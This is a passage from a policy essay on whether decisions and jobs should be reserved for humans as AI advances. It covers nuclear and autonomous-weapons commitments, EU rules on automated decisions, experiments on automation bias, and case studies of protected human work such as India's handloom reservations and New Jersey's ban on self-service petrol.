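If the answer to any of these is no, the control is nominal. Suppose an official must approve 200 AI recommendations on disability benefits in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes and approving one without doing so takes one minute, she has time to read 20 files properly and must simply approve the other 180. If the system is wrong about ten claimants and she picks her 20 files at random, she will read one of those ten on average.

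Her department could fix this by giving every file its 15 minutes, but that would take 50 hours of work a day, or a little over six officials instead of one. Effective control would therefore cost about six times as much here, enough to draw a finance ministry's attention.

Lack of time is only one reason she might follow the system's recommendation. Accepting it takes one click, while departing from it requires a form that takes half an hour, and her manager keeps a tally of departures. If she approves a claimant whom the system flagged and he turns out to be a fraud, her name is on the file. She is still free to disagree with the system, but she will probably stop doing so after a few months.

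### Nuclear weapons and war

Governments' clearest promises to reserve a decision for humans concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls the statement an encouraging precedent but faults it for leaving the commitment undefined.

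The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists seven nuclear-armed states that have now said something similar, but not Israel or North Korea. The Trump administration promised in May 2026 to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. Under the Pentagon's definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon can't engage a target until an operator selects and authorises it, and "on the loop" if the weapon acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. The nuclear states have not agreed what either phrase means for nuclear operations, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major ones about putting the principle into practice.

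A decision to launch nuclear weapons could fail the test even with a president in the loop, because the president might learn everything relevant to it from machines. A warning of incoming missiles leaves only minutes to respond, and AI may have sorted the sensor data, ranked the options and estimated the odds before anyone alerts the president. The American plan for joint military command uses AI to speed up commanders' decisions, and Fujimoto and Benz note that one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications.

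In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution that demanded human control over the whole nuclear command system as well as the launch decision, and urged nuclear states to publish policies that put this into effect. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. So although most nuclear-armed states had promised much the same thing in their own words, none voted for the resolution, probably because they prefer a promise they can interpret themselves.

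The newest promise covers conventional war too. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes what the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that November. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules are very different, because an attack on a city is major but a drone's choice between three trucks may not be. "Involved" is also weaker than "in charge". In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

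Negotiators in Geneva have gone into far more detail under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Their expert group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a report that includes a requirement for human judgement and control.

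The states that agreed to those words read them differently. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

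The Red Cross thought the draft needed strengthening even before those changes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer had a clause limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then civilians again. A commander who approved the bus as a target in the morning has made no decision about the people on it in the afternoon. The longer a weapon operates after someone approves its mission, the less actual control that person has over it.

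When the full conference met in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes how major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Americans favoured voluntary norms, and the Russians argued that existing law was enough. Experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is legally binding. The conference's Swiss president called this outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it.

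Another Arms Control Association article, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, recommends a binding agreement among the nuclear powers, along with automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak is more dependable than a promise because it works even if the officer on duty is tired or deferential.

### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, typically an automatic refusal of credit. An EU resident who thinks a decision has breached this right can go to court. The exceptions are wide, since a machine may decide if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. For contracts and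 consent, the person can still put their case and contest the result, but a human steps in only after the machine has decided and only if the person asks.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a bank could have a clerk approve automated decisions without reviewing them. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in their guidelines, which require the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

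In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay. A woman whom a lender had turned down asked how SCHUFA had scored her, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, firms could escape the limits on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR by having one company calculate the score and another formally approve or refuse the loan.

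The ruling is based on what happens in practice, so it is the closest thing in European law to a test of effective control. By the same reasoning, the benefits official's department would struggle to show that she decides anything. But the court did not specify how often a human must depart from the score, and a lender that follows an excellent score 97% of the time may be reviewing each case carefully or simply accepting the score.

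Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, public benefits and courts, to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The article requires human oversight but mostly leaves open whether a human must make the decision. The Act's preamble goes further for courts, stating that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble is not binding on its own.

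None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the main date to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Britain, which inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most fully automated decisions are now lawful there if people can get a human to review them, though the limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Legislators have treated these rules more as ordinary regulation, which they can adjust when businesses complain, than as permanent reservations.

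### Who can hold the power to decide

Some American states have taken a broader approach by denying AI the legal standing through which decisions take effect. A 2022 Idaho law bars AI, animals and features of the environment from legal personhood. North Dakota followed with a ban on AI personhood in 2023, and Utah did so in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and forbidding them to marry, own property or serve as company directors.

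Laws that bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors are easy to apply because registries and courts already check who owns a house or sits on a board. They prevent a machine from accumulating property in its own name, but do little about a company whose human directors approve whatever its AI proposes, since the company is already a legal person and its directors are human. Professional licensing laws can fail in the same way.

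Albania has gone in the opposite direction, at least in appearance. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. A machine can't be jailed for misconduct, but it also has no relatives in the construction business to favor, which is an argument for giving it the job. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

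The presidential decree made Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, so a human formally still held the power. That control is only nominal if Rama's government simply signs off on the winning bids Diella selects. But if officials can change the selection criteria when they dislike the winner, the old opportunities for corruption remain and are harder to see.

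### Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

The laws assume that a human who is free to disagree with a machine will do so when it matters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding the AI helped where people were better than it, but adding people made results worse where the AI was better. In one bird-identification task, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

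The systems in those experiments are primitive by today's standards, but the pattern matters more now because, as AI improves, more decisions come to resemble the hotel review case.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Some participants received recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one race. People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was severely biased, they chose candidates of the favoured race in up to 90% of cases.

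Training may not be enough to make human oversight of AI reliable. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of the doctors saw correct AI recommendations in every case, while the others saw deliberate errors in three of the six. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, though all the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small, but recently trained doctors are the kind of people lawmakers would want overseeing AI.

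Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. Compared with people who had no AI, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. The pattern held under time pressure, and also when participants received payment and feedback for each answer.

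These participants could pass most of the test, because they had authority over their answers and lost nothing by refusing the advice. Many had effective control but did not use it, and no law can force them to.

They may also lose it through disuse, as Krook fears. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in workload or patients could explain part of the fall.

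People can also fail to benefit from a system that performs better than they do. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. They often left out details that the model needed, or missed the right answer when the model gave it. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting users to supply missing details.

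### Deferring to a better system, or overriding it

These findings weaken the case for reserving decisions for humans. It is hard to see what a human adds by always following the machine, and overriding a machine that is usually right means more people suffer from mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the American bail judges they studied performed worse than the algorithm would have when they overruled its risk score. The other 10% did better, so overriding can help, but a law that reserves a decision for judges also gives it to those who do worse than the algorithm.

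Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a human overrides it 60 times, correctly in 20 cases and wrongly in 40. Errors rise from 50 to 70. If accuracy were the only aim, reserving the final decision for a human would have made things worse, and would do more damage as the system improved.

The usual reply is that accuracy is not the only aim, and that some choices matter partly because of who makes them. Nobody audits an election to see whether the voters chose the ablest candidate, and a machine that could identify that candidate would still have no right to appoint them. Most people also wouldn't let a matchmaking program marry them to a stranger, even if it had an excellent record.

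This reply also gives a sensible account of deference. A judge who understands the machine's reasons and agrees with them has made a decision, just as a judge does when persuaded by a barrister, but a judge who would have signed the opposite recommendation just as readily has not. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two. A court could help to do so by requiring judges to write down a provisional view before they see the machine's, though this would take longer and cost more.

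The argument from self-rule has limits, because it gives people a much stronger claim to make their own mistakes than to make mistakes about someone else. When a country reserves the choice of its government for humans, its own people bear the consequences. But when a hospital reserves diagnosis for doctors, the patient bears the consequences, and would probably care more about a correct diagnosis than about the doctor's independence. Reservation is therefore easiest to defend for decisions about what a community values or will risk, such as whether to go to war, and hardest for questions of fact with grave results.

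A human-only court has to decide both what happened and how to punish it. Whether the defendant was in the house that night is a question of fact, and an innocent defendant has every reason to want the most accurate fact-finder available. How severely to punish the guilty depends partly on what the community thinks they deserve, and AI has no correct answer to match on that question. The court could let AI establish the facts and reserve sentencing for humans. But a guilty verdict is also an act of condemnation, and many people would want it to come from someone who could be put on trial themselves. If the court reserves the verdict for humans for that reason, it should also let defendants use an AI finding of innocence on appeal.

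## Work reserved for humans

When a country lets only humans pass sentence, it keeps judges employed as a side effect, but protecting jobs may be the whole purpose of a rule that lets only humans work as midwives. In that case, patients get more expensive or worse care, so the rule's supporters have to show that the work is valuable enough to justify this.

Work can stay human in three ways. A law can close it to machines, as the midwives' licensing law does. An employer can promise a union not to automate it. Or buyers can prefer that a human do it, as audiences for chess and concerts do. Only a law can create a reserved human domain in the full sense, because an employer's promise usually ends with the contract and buyers can change their minds.

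### Would cash do as well?

The most common reason for reserving work for humans is to protect their income. Suppose a human barber charges 40 for a haircut and a machine would charge 2. A law that reserves haircuts for humans makes each customer pay 38 more. The state could instead let machines cut hair, tax each haircut at 38 and give the money to the former barber. Customers would still pay 40, and the barber would get 38 per haircut instead of 40, without having to work. Taxing something else would be better, because people who can't afford 40 could then get haircuts too.

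The economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, using a formal model in which a planner tries to maximise total welfare. As machines produce more, the planner phases out human work, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least, and shares income equally. Many welfare systems instead push the least productive people into work.

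The practical drawback of cash payments is that the government has to fund them. When Korinek and Juelfs wrote, paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up almost all federal revenue. A generous dividend therefore has to wait until machines bring enough growth to fund it, and barbers may lose their customers before then. A reservation costs the treasury nothing, which makes it easier to pass and harder to cut, but it costs a poor customer the same 38 as a rich one.

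Another reason to reserve work for humans is to preserve their skills. Cash does this badly, because a surgeon who stays at home on a pension will forget how to operate. The Polish colonoscopy figures suggest that doctors can lose skill just by working alongside AI. A country may want people who can take over if the machines fail or their owner withdraws them, but it doesn't have to reserve a whole occupation to have them. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, in case ships lost satellite positioning, while the Navy went on using satellites. A health service could likewise pay a few hundred surgeons to stay in practice while machines did most operations.

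Work also gives people meaning and identity. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, someone who values these enough should keep working even if the work produces nothing, and no sum of money could compensate some people for losing them. People who know they like their work can continue it on a basic income, so these benefits don't justify a law. Korinek and Juelfs would subsidise work only if it also benefits other people, for instance by supporting political stability, or if workers underestimate what it does for them. The best subsidy equals the value of those two benefits, and it becomes a tax when the work does harm.

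It is hard to tell how much meaning people would lose without work. The research that Korinek and Juelfs review links losing a job to worse health, social withdrawal and worse school results for the workers' children. Retirement also ends work, but it makes people happier on average. Retired people have an income, and everyone agrees that they have earned it. Korinek and Juelfs hope that a whole society could retire in this spirit, though they think it may take a new generation to embrace the idea. They also cite Gallup's finding that about 65% of American employees, and nearly 85% worldwide, are not engaged at work. Most of these employees' jobs are probably not worth reserving for the sake of meaning.

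Bargaining power is the hardest thing to replace with cash, because people who live on a dividend depend on whoever pays it and can't strike as workers can. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast let employers mechanise the ports in return for about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The dockworkers got this money because they could refuse the machines. Someone whose job a machine could do for a twentieth of the price has such leverage only while the law keeps the machine out. Workers could also lose political influence, which is much stronger than a union's leverage over its employer.

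### How the cost grows

A cheaper machine barely increases the cost of reserving work for humans. If the machine haircut became free, customers would lose 40 per haircut instead of 38. The loss could exceed 40 only if the barber's price rose, which it probably would over time.

| | Human price | Machine price | Extra cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| The machine becomes free | 40 | 0 | 40 |
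| The barber's pay doubles | 80 | 2 | 78 |
| Both | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The usual reason for such a rise is cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet still takes four players half an hour to perform, as it did two centuries ago. A factory worker now makes many times more in that half hour and earns more for it, so orchestras have to raise pay too, or their musicians will leave for better-paid work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, even though musicians play as well as before. Audiences can usually afford the increase because their own pay has also risen.

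Advanced AI might stop this process, because barbers who have no other job to go to can't use one to demand a rise. But a dividend would have a similar effect. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, the lowest wage at which a person will work is

w = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

where T is the person's income from other sources, c₀ is the cost of subsistence, v′(1) is the value of the first bit of free time they would give up, and u′ is the value of a little more spending money. The richer people are, the less they care about extra money, so u′ falls and w rises. If twice the spare income makes an extra dollar worth half as much, then doubling someone's spare income doubles the wage they will insist on.

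In a rich society, work reserved for humans would become very expensive if people dislike it, but could become cheap if they enjoy it. Few people with the $1.6 million dividend described in *AI 2040* would deliver babies at four in the morning for today's pay, while some would act in plays for free.

Differences in quality have no such limit. If human surgeons lose three patients in every thousand and a machine loses one, reserving surgery for humans causes two more deaths per thousand operations. The loss grows once machines can treat conditions that no human surgeon can. Patients can't make up for it by paying more, but giving surgeons cash instead of reserving their work would avoid these deaths. Reserving surgery therefore requires much more caution than reserving haircuts.

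### Work that machines might leave alone

Some work might stay human without a law because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where AGI can do any job given enough computing power. It divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes extremely valuable. This may include producing food and energy, science, logistics and national security. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, and may include crafts, literature, hospitality and the work of judges.

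In the model, AI systems eventually take over all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Humans may keep some supplementary work entirely, but their pay can't exceed the cost of replacing them with AI. If the computing power to do an hour of a designer's work costs $30, nobody will pay a designer more than $30 an hour. If so many people want to be designers that they will accept $20, the work stays human, because the computing power is more useful elsewhere.

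Restrepo expects wages to stay above zero and, on average, to exceed today's, while labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. The model measures people's contribution by the computing power needed to replace it. At the highest estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second per brain, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10²⁷. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would put the human share at about one part in 10²⁶.

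Fortune (2026) described the paper as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo says only that much of today's work may never be automated. Even if that is right, it offers workers little security, because the work stays with people only as long as their labor is cheap.

Restrepo does not discuss laws that keep machines out, but the model suggests which ones an economy could adopt without much harm to growth. Suppose a country reserves its docks for humans and its factories double their output every year. After ten years, the same dockworkers have about a thousand times as much cargo to move, and the price of moving a container has risen enormously. Reserving pottery would not create such a bottleneck. Courts are a less certain case than Restrepo's list implies, because a larger economy may produce more lawsuits, but a country could reserve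 criminal trials for humans and let machines settle commercial disputes.

Therapy is Restrepo's strongest challenge to belief in the human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI system that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. Restrepo doubts that people would still insist on a human. If they wouldn't, a law reserving therapy for humans would protect therapists by stopping patients from choosing AI.

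### India's handlooms

India has reserved certain kinds of cloth for hand weavers since 1950, making this one of the longest trials of protecting human work from machines. The government first used general orders on textiles and essential goods, which mill owners and others repeatedly challenged in court. India's Parliament then gave the policy its own statute, *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985*. In explaining the bill, the government admitted that handlooms suffered from "inherent technological constraints" and could not compete with mills and power looms in an open market. Supporters of reserving work for humans would likewise have to admit that those workers could not compete with AI on the open market.

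The Act defines reserved work by the tool used. Reserved articles may be woven only on a handloom, which is any loom other than a power loom. In August 1986 the government reserved 22 articles, including saris, towels and blankets. According to a minister's reply in the Rajya Sabha's *Reservation of Articles for Exclusive Production by Handlooms* (1994), courts suspended the law from November 1987. The Supreme Court upheld it in February 1993, in Mohan's (1993) judgment in *Parvej Aktar And Ors vs Union Of India And Ors*. The protection was thus largely unenforced for more than five of its first seven years. In July 1996 a new order cut the list to 11 articles, according to a court document on Indian Kanoon, an online law library.

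The remaining reservations are very detailed. The Lok Sabha's *Handloom Articles* (2006), a minister's reply to the lower house of parliament, sets them out. A lungi, a cloth that men wrap around the waist, is reserved if it is at least 110 centimetres wide, has at least 64 lengthwise threads to the inch and has a check or stripe pattern. A mill can therefore legally weave a plain lungi, or a striped one that is slightly too narrow. Lawmakers who reserve work by describing the product will always have this problem, because the machine's owner can change the product.

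Inspectors have checked many power looms but seldom brought a case. In 2005–06 they checked 193,615 looms, which led to 33 police cases, or about one for every 5,900 looms, and 10 convictions. Lokmat Times reports 1,114,667 inspections and 218 police cases over almost four years up to February 2022, or about one case for every 5,100 inspections. Mill owners may have been obeying the law almost perfectly, or inspectors may have been missing or ignoring violations. The government could not say which, since it told the Lok Sabha that it had not surveyed how power-loom production affected the reserved goods.

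The number of handloom workers in India fell from 6.55 million in 1995–96 to 4.33 million in 2009–10, according to figures that a minister gave the Lok Sabha. The latest census, in 2019–20, counted 3.52 million, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026), the government's press office. The number therefore fell by nearly half in 24 years, all after the Supreme Court had restored the law. The minister said the causes included competition from mills and power looms, expensive credit and failing cooperatives. Power looms make about 58% of India's cloth, according to NCAER (2025), an economic research council in Delhi.

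The reservation may still have slowed the decline, but there is no similar country without one for comparison. The weavers who stayed also had more work. The average weaver worked 197 days a year in 1995–96 and 234 in 2009–10, and the share working full-time rose from 44% to 64%. But they remained poor. Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020) reports that 67% of handloom households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, about $70, in the latest census. Reserving a product for handlooms doesn't make customers pay a decent price for it when they can buy something similar from a mill.

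The Act lets the government permit power looms to make a reserved article solely for export if handlooms can't meet demand abroad. India can require Indians to buy handwoven cloth of a certain kind, but it can't stop foreign buyers from choosing a competitor's cloth.

Parliament has kept the law and recently changed its penalties. Since 16 June 2026, the fine has been 10,000 to 25,000 rupees per loom, up from a maximum of 5,000, and the longest prison term has been three months, down from six. Apparel Resources reported that an official in the state of Tamil Nadu was still warning power-loom owners in July 2026 not to produce the 11 articles.

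### India's small factories

India ran a much larger reservation for small manufacturers. From the 1960s it allowed only factories with limited investment in machinery to make certain goods, believing that small workshops would employ more people. García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas (2014), in *The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors*, count 177 reserved products in 1974 and 847 in 1989. They found no clear principle behind the choices, which included steel tables but not wooden ones.

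The investment limit around 2002 was 10 million rupees, then about $200,000. García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas cite an estimate that an efficient shirt factory needs 500 sewing machines, whereas Indian factories that supplied the home market had 20 on average. An owner who bought better equipment could exceed the limit and lose the right to make the product, so the rule discouraged the most capable firms from improving. High import barriers hid the resulting inefficiency for decades by keeping out cheaper foreign goods.

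The government began removing products from the list in 1997, had only 20 left by 2010, and removed the last of them in 2015. García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas built a model of the Indian economy as it was in 2001 to estimate how much the policy reduced output. In their model, good managers can move to unrestricted industries, which reduces the loss. Even so, lifting the restrictions in the model raised output per worker by 123% in the reserved goods, 6.8% in manufacturing and 2% in the whole economy, of which reserved goods made up only about 4%.

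Martin, Nataraj and Harrison (2017), in *In With the Big, Out With the Small*, studied what happened when the restrictions ended. Before the reform, the programme covered a quarter of all formally registered factories. Districts made different products, so some lost far more protection than others, and Martin and colleagues compared them between 2000 and 2007. An average loss of protection was associated with a 6% rise in a district's factory employment. New firms and those that had been held back by the limit grew, while smaller established firms shrank. They found no significant effect on employment in informal workshops, so the new factory jobs don't seem to have come at the workshops' expense.

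A policy meant to create jobs had apparently been preventing them. That result would not carry over to AI, because the large factories that moved in needed people to run their machines, whereas machine salons would hire hardly anyone if a country stopped reserving haircuts for humans. The productivity figures are more relevant, and so is a later finding about quality. According to *Removing Small-Scale Reservations And Quality Upgradation* (Pahurkar, 2025), existing firms made better products once their goods came off the list, although large and productive firms accounted for most of the improvement. Protected human workers could also go decades without a reason to improve.

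### Masseurs and petrol attendants

South Korea licenses only people with impaired vision as masseurs. The practice began under Japanese colonial rule, lapsed after the Second World War and returned in 1963. In May 2006 the Constitutional Court struck it down because it denied sighted people a free choice of occupation. Some blind masseurs jumped from bridges into the Han River in protest. The National Assembly wrote the reservation into a statute within months, and in 2008 the same court upheld it, reasoning that blind people had almost no other way to earn a living.

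Sighted masseurs have widely ignored the rule. At the time of the 2008 ruling there were about 7,000 licensed blind masseurs, while most estimates put the number of unlicensed masseurs well above 100,000. The reservation still helped blind masseurs because it kept most people out of the legal trade. Korinek and Juelfs describe an economy where somebody has to switch on the machines each morning. Human labour is essential there, but wages fall below subsistence because so many people compete for so little work. Wages in an occupation reserved for all humans could fall in the same way if machines had taken most other jobs. South Korea avoids this by reserving massage for a small group, but that doesn't help people outside the group.

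The Korean law also excludes sighted people rather than machines, so it is a limited precedent for reserving work for humans. South Koreans have legally bought massage chairs in large numbers.

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gas since 1949, when lawmakers cited the danger of fire. Rival station owners had wanted the law because a cheaper self-service station was taking their customers. Oregon passed its own ban in 1951, and its legislature later listed youth unemployment as one of the reasons for keeping it. These laws kept attendants from being replaced by customers, who work unpaid and need only a pump that is simple enough to use. Customers have taken over many other jobs in this way, such as scanning groceries at self-service checkouts, and a law that restricted only machines would not prevent it.

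Oregon lifted its ban on self-service petrol in stages. It allowed self-service in rural counties first at night, then at all hours from 2018, and extended it across the state in 2023. Stations there may now make up to half their pumps self-service, and in the more populous counties they must staff the rest and charge the same price at both. New Jersey still bans self-service entirely. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, about three-quarters of the state's residents said they preferred to have someone else pump their petrol.

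Low cost helps to explain why New Jersey's ban on self-service gas has survived. If an attendant costs $20 an hour and serves 20 cars in that time, each driver pays an extra dollar, or 2.5% of a $40 purchase. The extra $38 for a human barber is 95% of a $40 bill. Drivers also notice the service they get for their dollar, especially when it rains and they can stay in the car, while shoppers who buy a towel in India get no such service from the weaver.

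### Therapists and dockworkers

Illinois was among the first places to reserve a kind of work for humans by specifically restricting AI. A law that took effect in August 2025 forbids anyone from offering therapy by AI, and forbids licensed therapists from letting AI talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and billing and, with the client's consent, for some other support such as keeping notes. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material.

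Those exemptions are sensible, but they show how hard it is to define the work. Someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about their panic attacks may be getting advice, company or therapy. A company that advertises a therapy app is easy to find, but a general chatbot that people use for the same purpose can keep its users as long as nobody calls it a therapist. People who can't afford a human therapist might therefore move from a specialised system to a general one, which is probably not what the lawmakers wanted.

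Other American states have reserved only professional titles for humans. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI systems from implying that they hold a health professional's licence, and Oregon has barred them from calling themselves nurses. These laws protect patients from deception but still let them choose AI care. If patients prefer human nurses, honest labelling may be enough to protect nurses' jobs. Otherwise, only reserving the work itself will save those jobs, even though this overrides patients' wishes.

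Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have protected their work by contract. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, went on strike for three days in October 2024, and its members approved a six-year contract the following February. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may introduce partly automated cranes, but only if they guarantee jobs for union members. Wages rise by about 62% over the six years.

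A contract has advantages over a statute. The union knows the docks, so it can spot a forbidden machine more easily than a government inspector, and it can stop work if the employer cheats. But the agreement ends on 30 September 2030, and the union will then have to win the same protection again against better machines. Restrepo's model suggests that the protection will also become more expensive to keep, since logistics is listed as a probable bottleneck. Shippers can also send cargo through Canada or the automated terminals on the West Coast. The dockworkers may eventually do better to sell their right to refuse the machines while employers still need to buy it, as the West Coast union did in 1960.

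### When buyers want a human

Korinek and Juelfs call a job "nostalgic" if people hire a human merely for being human, though a machine would do the work better and more cheaply. They suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Such jobs survive only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine has a better record, and have enough income to pay.

Chess has remained a human contest even though machines play it better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. The game has grown anyway, and the website Chess.com passed 200 million registered members in 2025. People still want to know which of two humans will win, even if a machine could beat both. To keep the contest human, organisers have to search players for hidden devices, and websites compare players' moves with those of chess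 programs and close the accounts of cheats. The fans' preference for human players would have little effect if organisers and websites didn't ban machine help.

Audiences can see that a live performer is human, but this is harder to tell with recorded music. When Ipsos ran a listening test for the streaming service Deezer in 2025, 97% of the 9,000 participants failed to pick out the tracks that AI had made. People could also mistake a robot priest for a human. Korinek and Juelfs point out that it might make small mistakes on purpose to avoid suspicion.

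Deezer has tried to solve the problem with labels. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), it reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, and that these account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically played by software to collect royalties. At that rate of fraud, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

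These figures don't show that listeners prefer human music, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and most new music by unknown humans attracts few listeners too. A better test would recommend labelled AI tracks as often as human ones and count how many people skipped them. Deezer's decision shows that a private company can protect human work without a law, at least while it has commercial reasons to do so. A rival that earned more from AI music would have reason to recommend it.

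People who sing, cook and carve for one another still need income to buy food and electricity from the outside economy. If a dividend or shares in the machines provide that income, human-made goods could become a large market, because rich people who can have any object for almost nothing may pay a great deal for one that a particular person made. If machine owners keep nearly all the income, performers will depend on the tastes of a few patrons.

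People may also give up work they are still free to do. Volunteer teams of hobbyists used to spend years rebuilding the source code of old video games from the finished programs, sharing their progress on a site called decomp.dev. By October 2026 some were using AI for this. The task suits AI agents because a computer can check automatically whether the rebuilt code matches the original. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that decomp.dev announced its closure on 15 October, saying that AI had broken the community side of the work.

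The closure casts doubt on the idea that people with a basic income can always find meaning in work they do for its own sake. These hobbyists never needed the money, so no dividend could replace what they had lost. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, a job stays equally meaningful when machines learn to do it. That seems right for chess, which people play for the contest, but wrong for people who enjoyed producing something that didn't exist yet and that others were waiting for.

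Reserving the work for humans would hardly have helped hobbyists who rebuild games. A law against rebuilding games with AI would have to be enforced in private homes, and anyone who only wanted to play the game would resent it. The hobbyists could agree to work by hand, as chess players agree not to use computers, and some may well do so. They would then have to enjoy the puzzle for its own sake, knowing that a machine could give them the answer.

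## Can a human domain survive faster-growing rivals?

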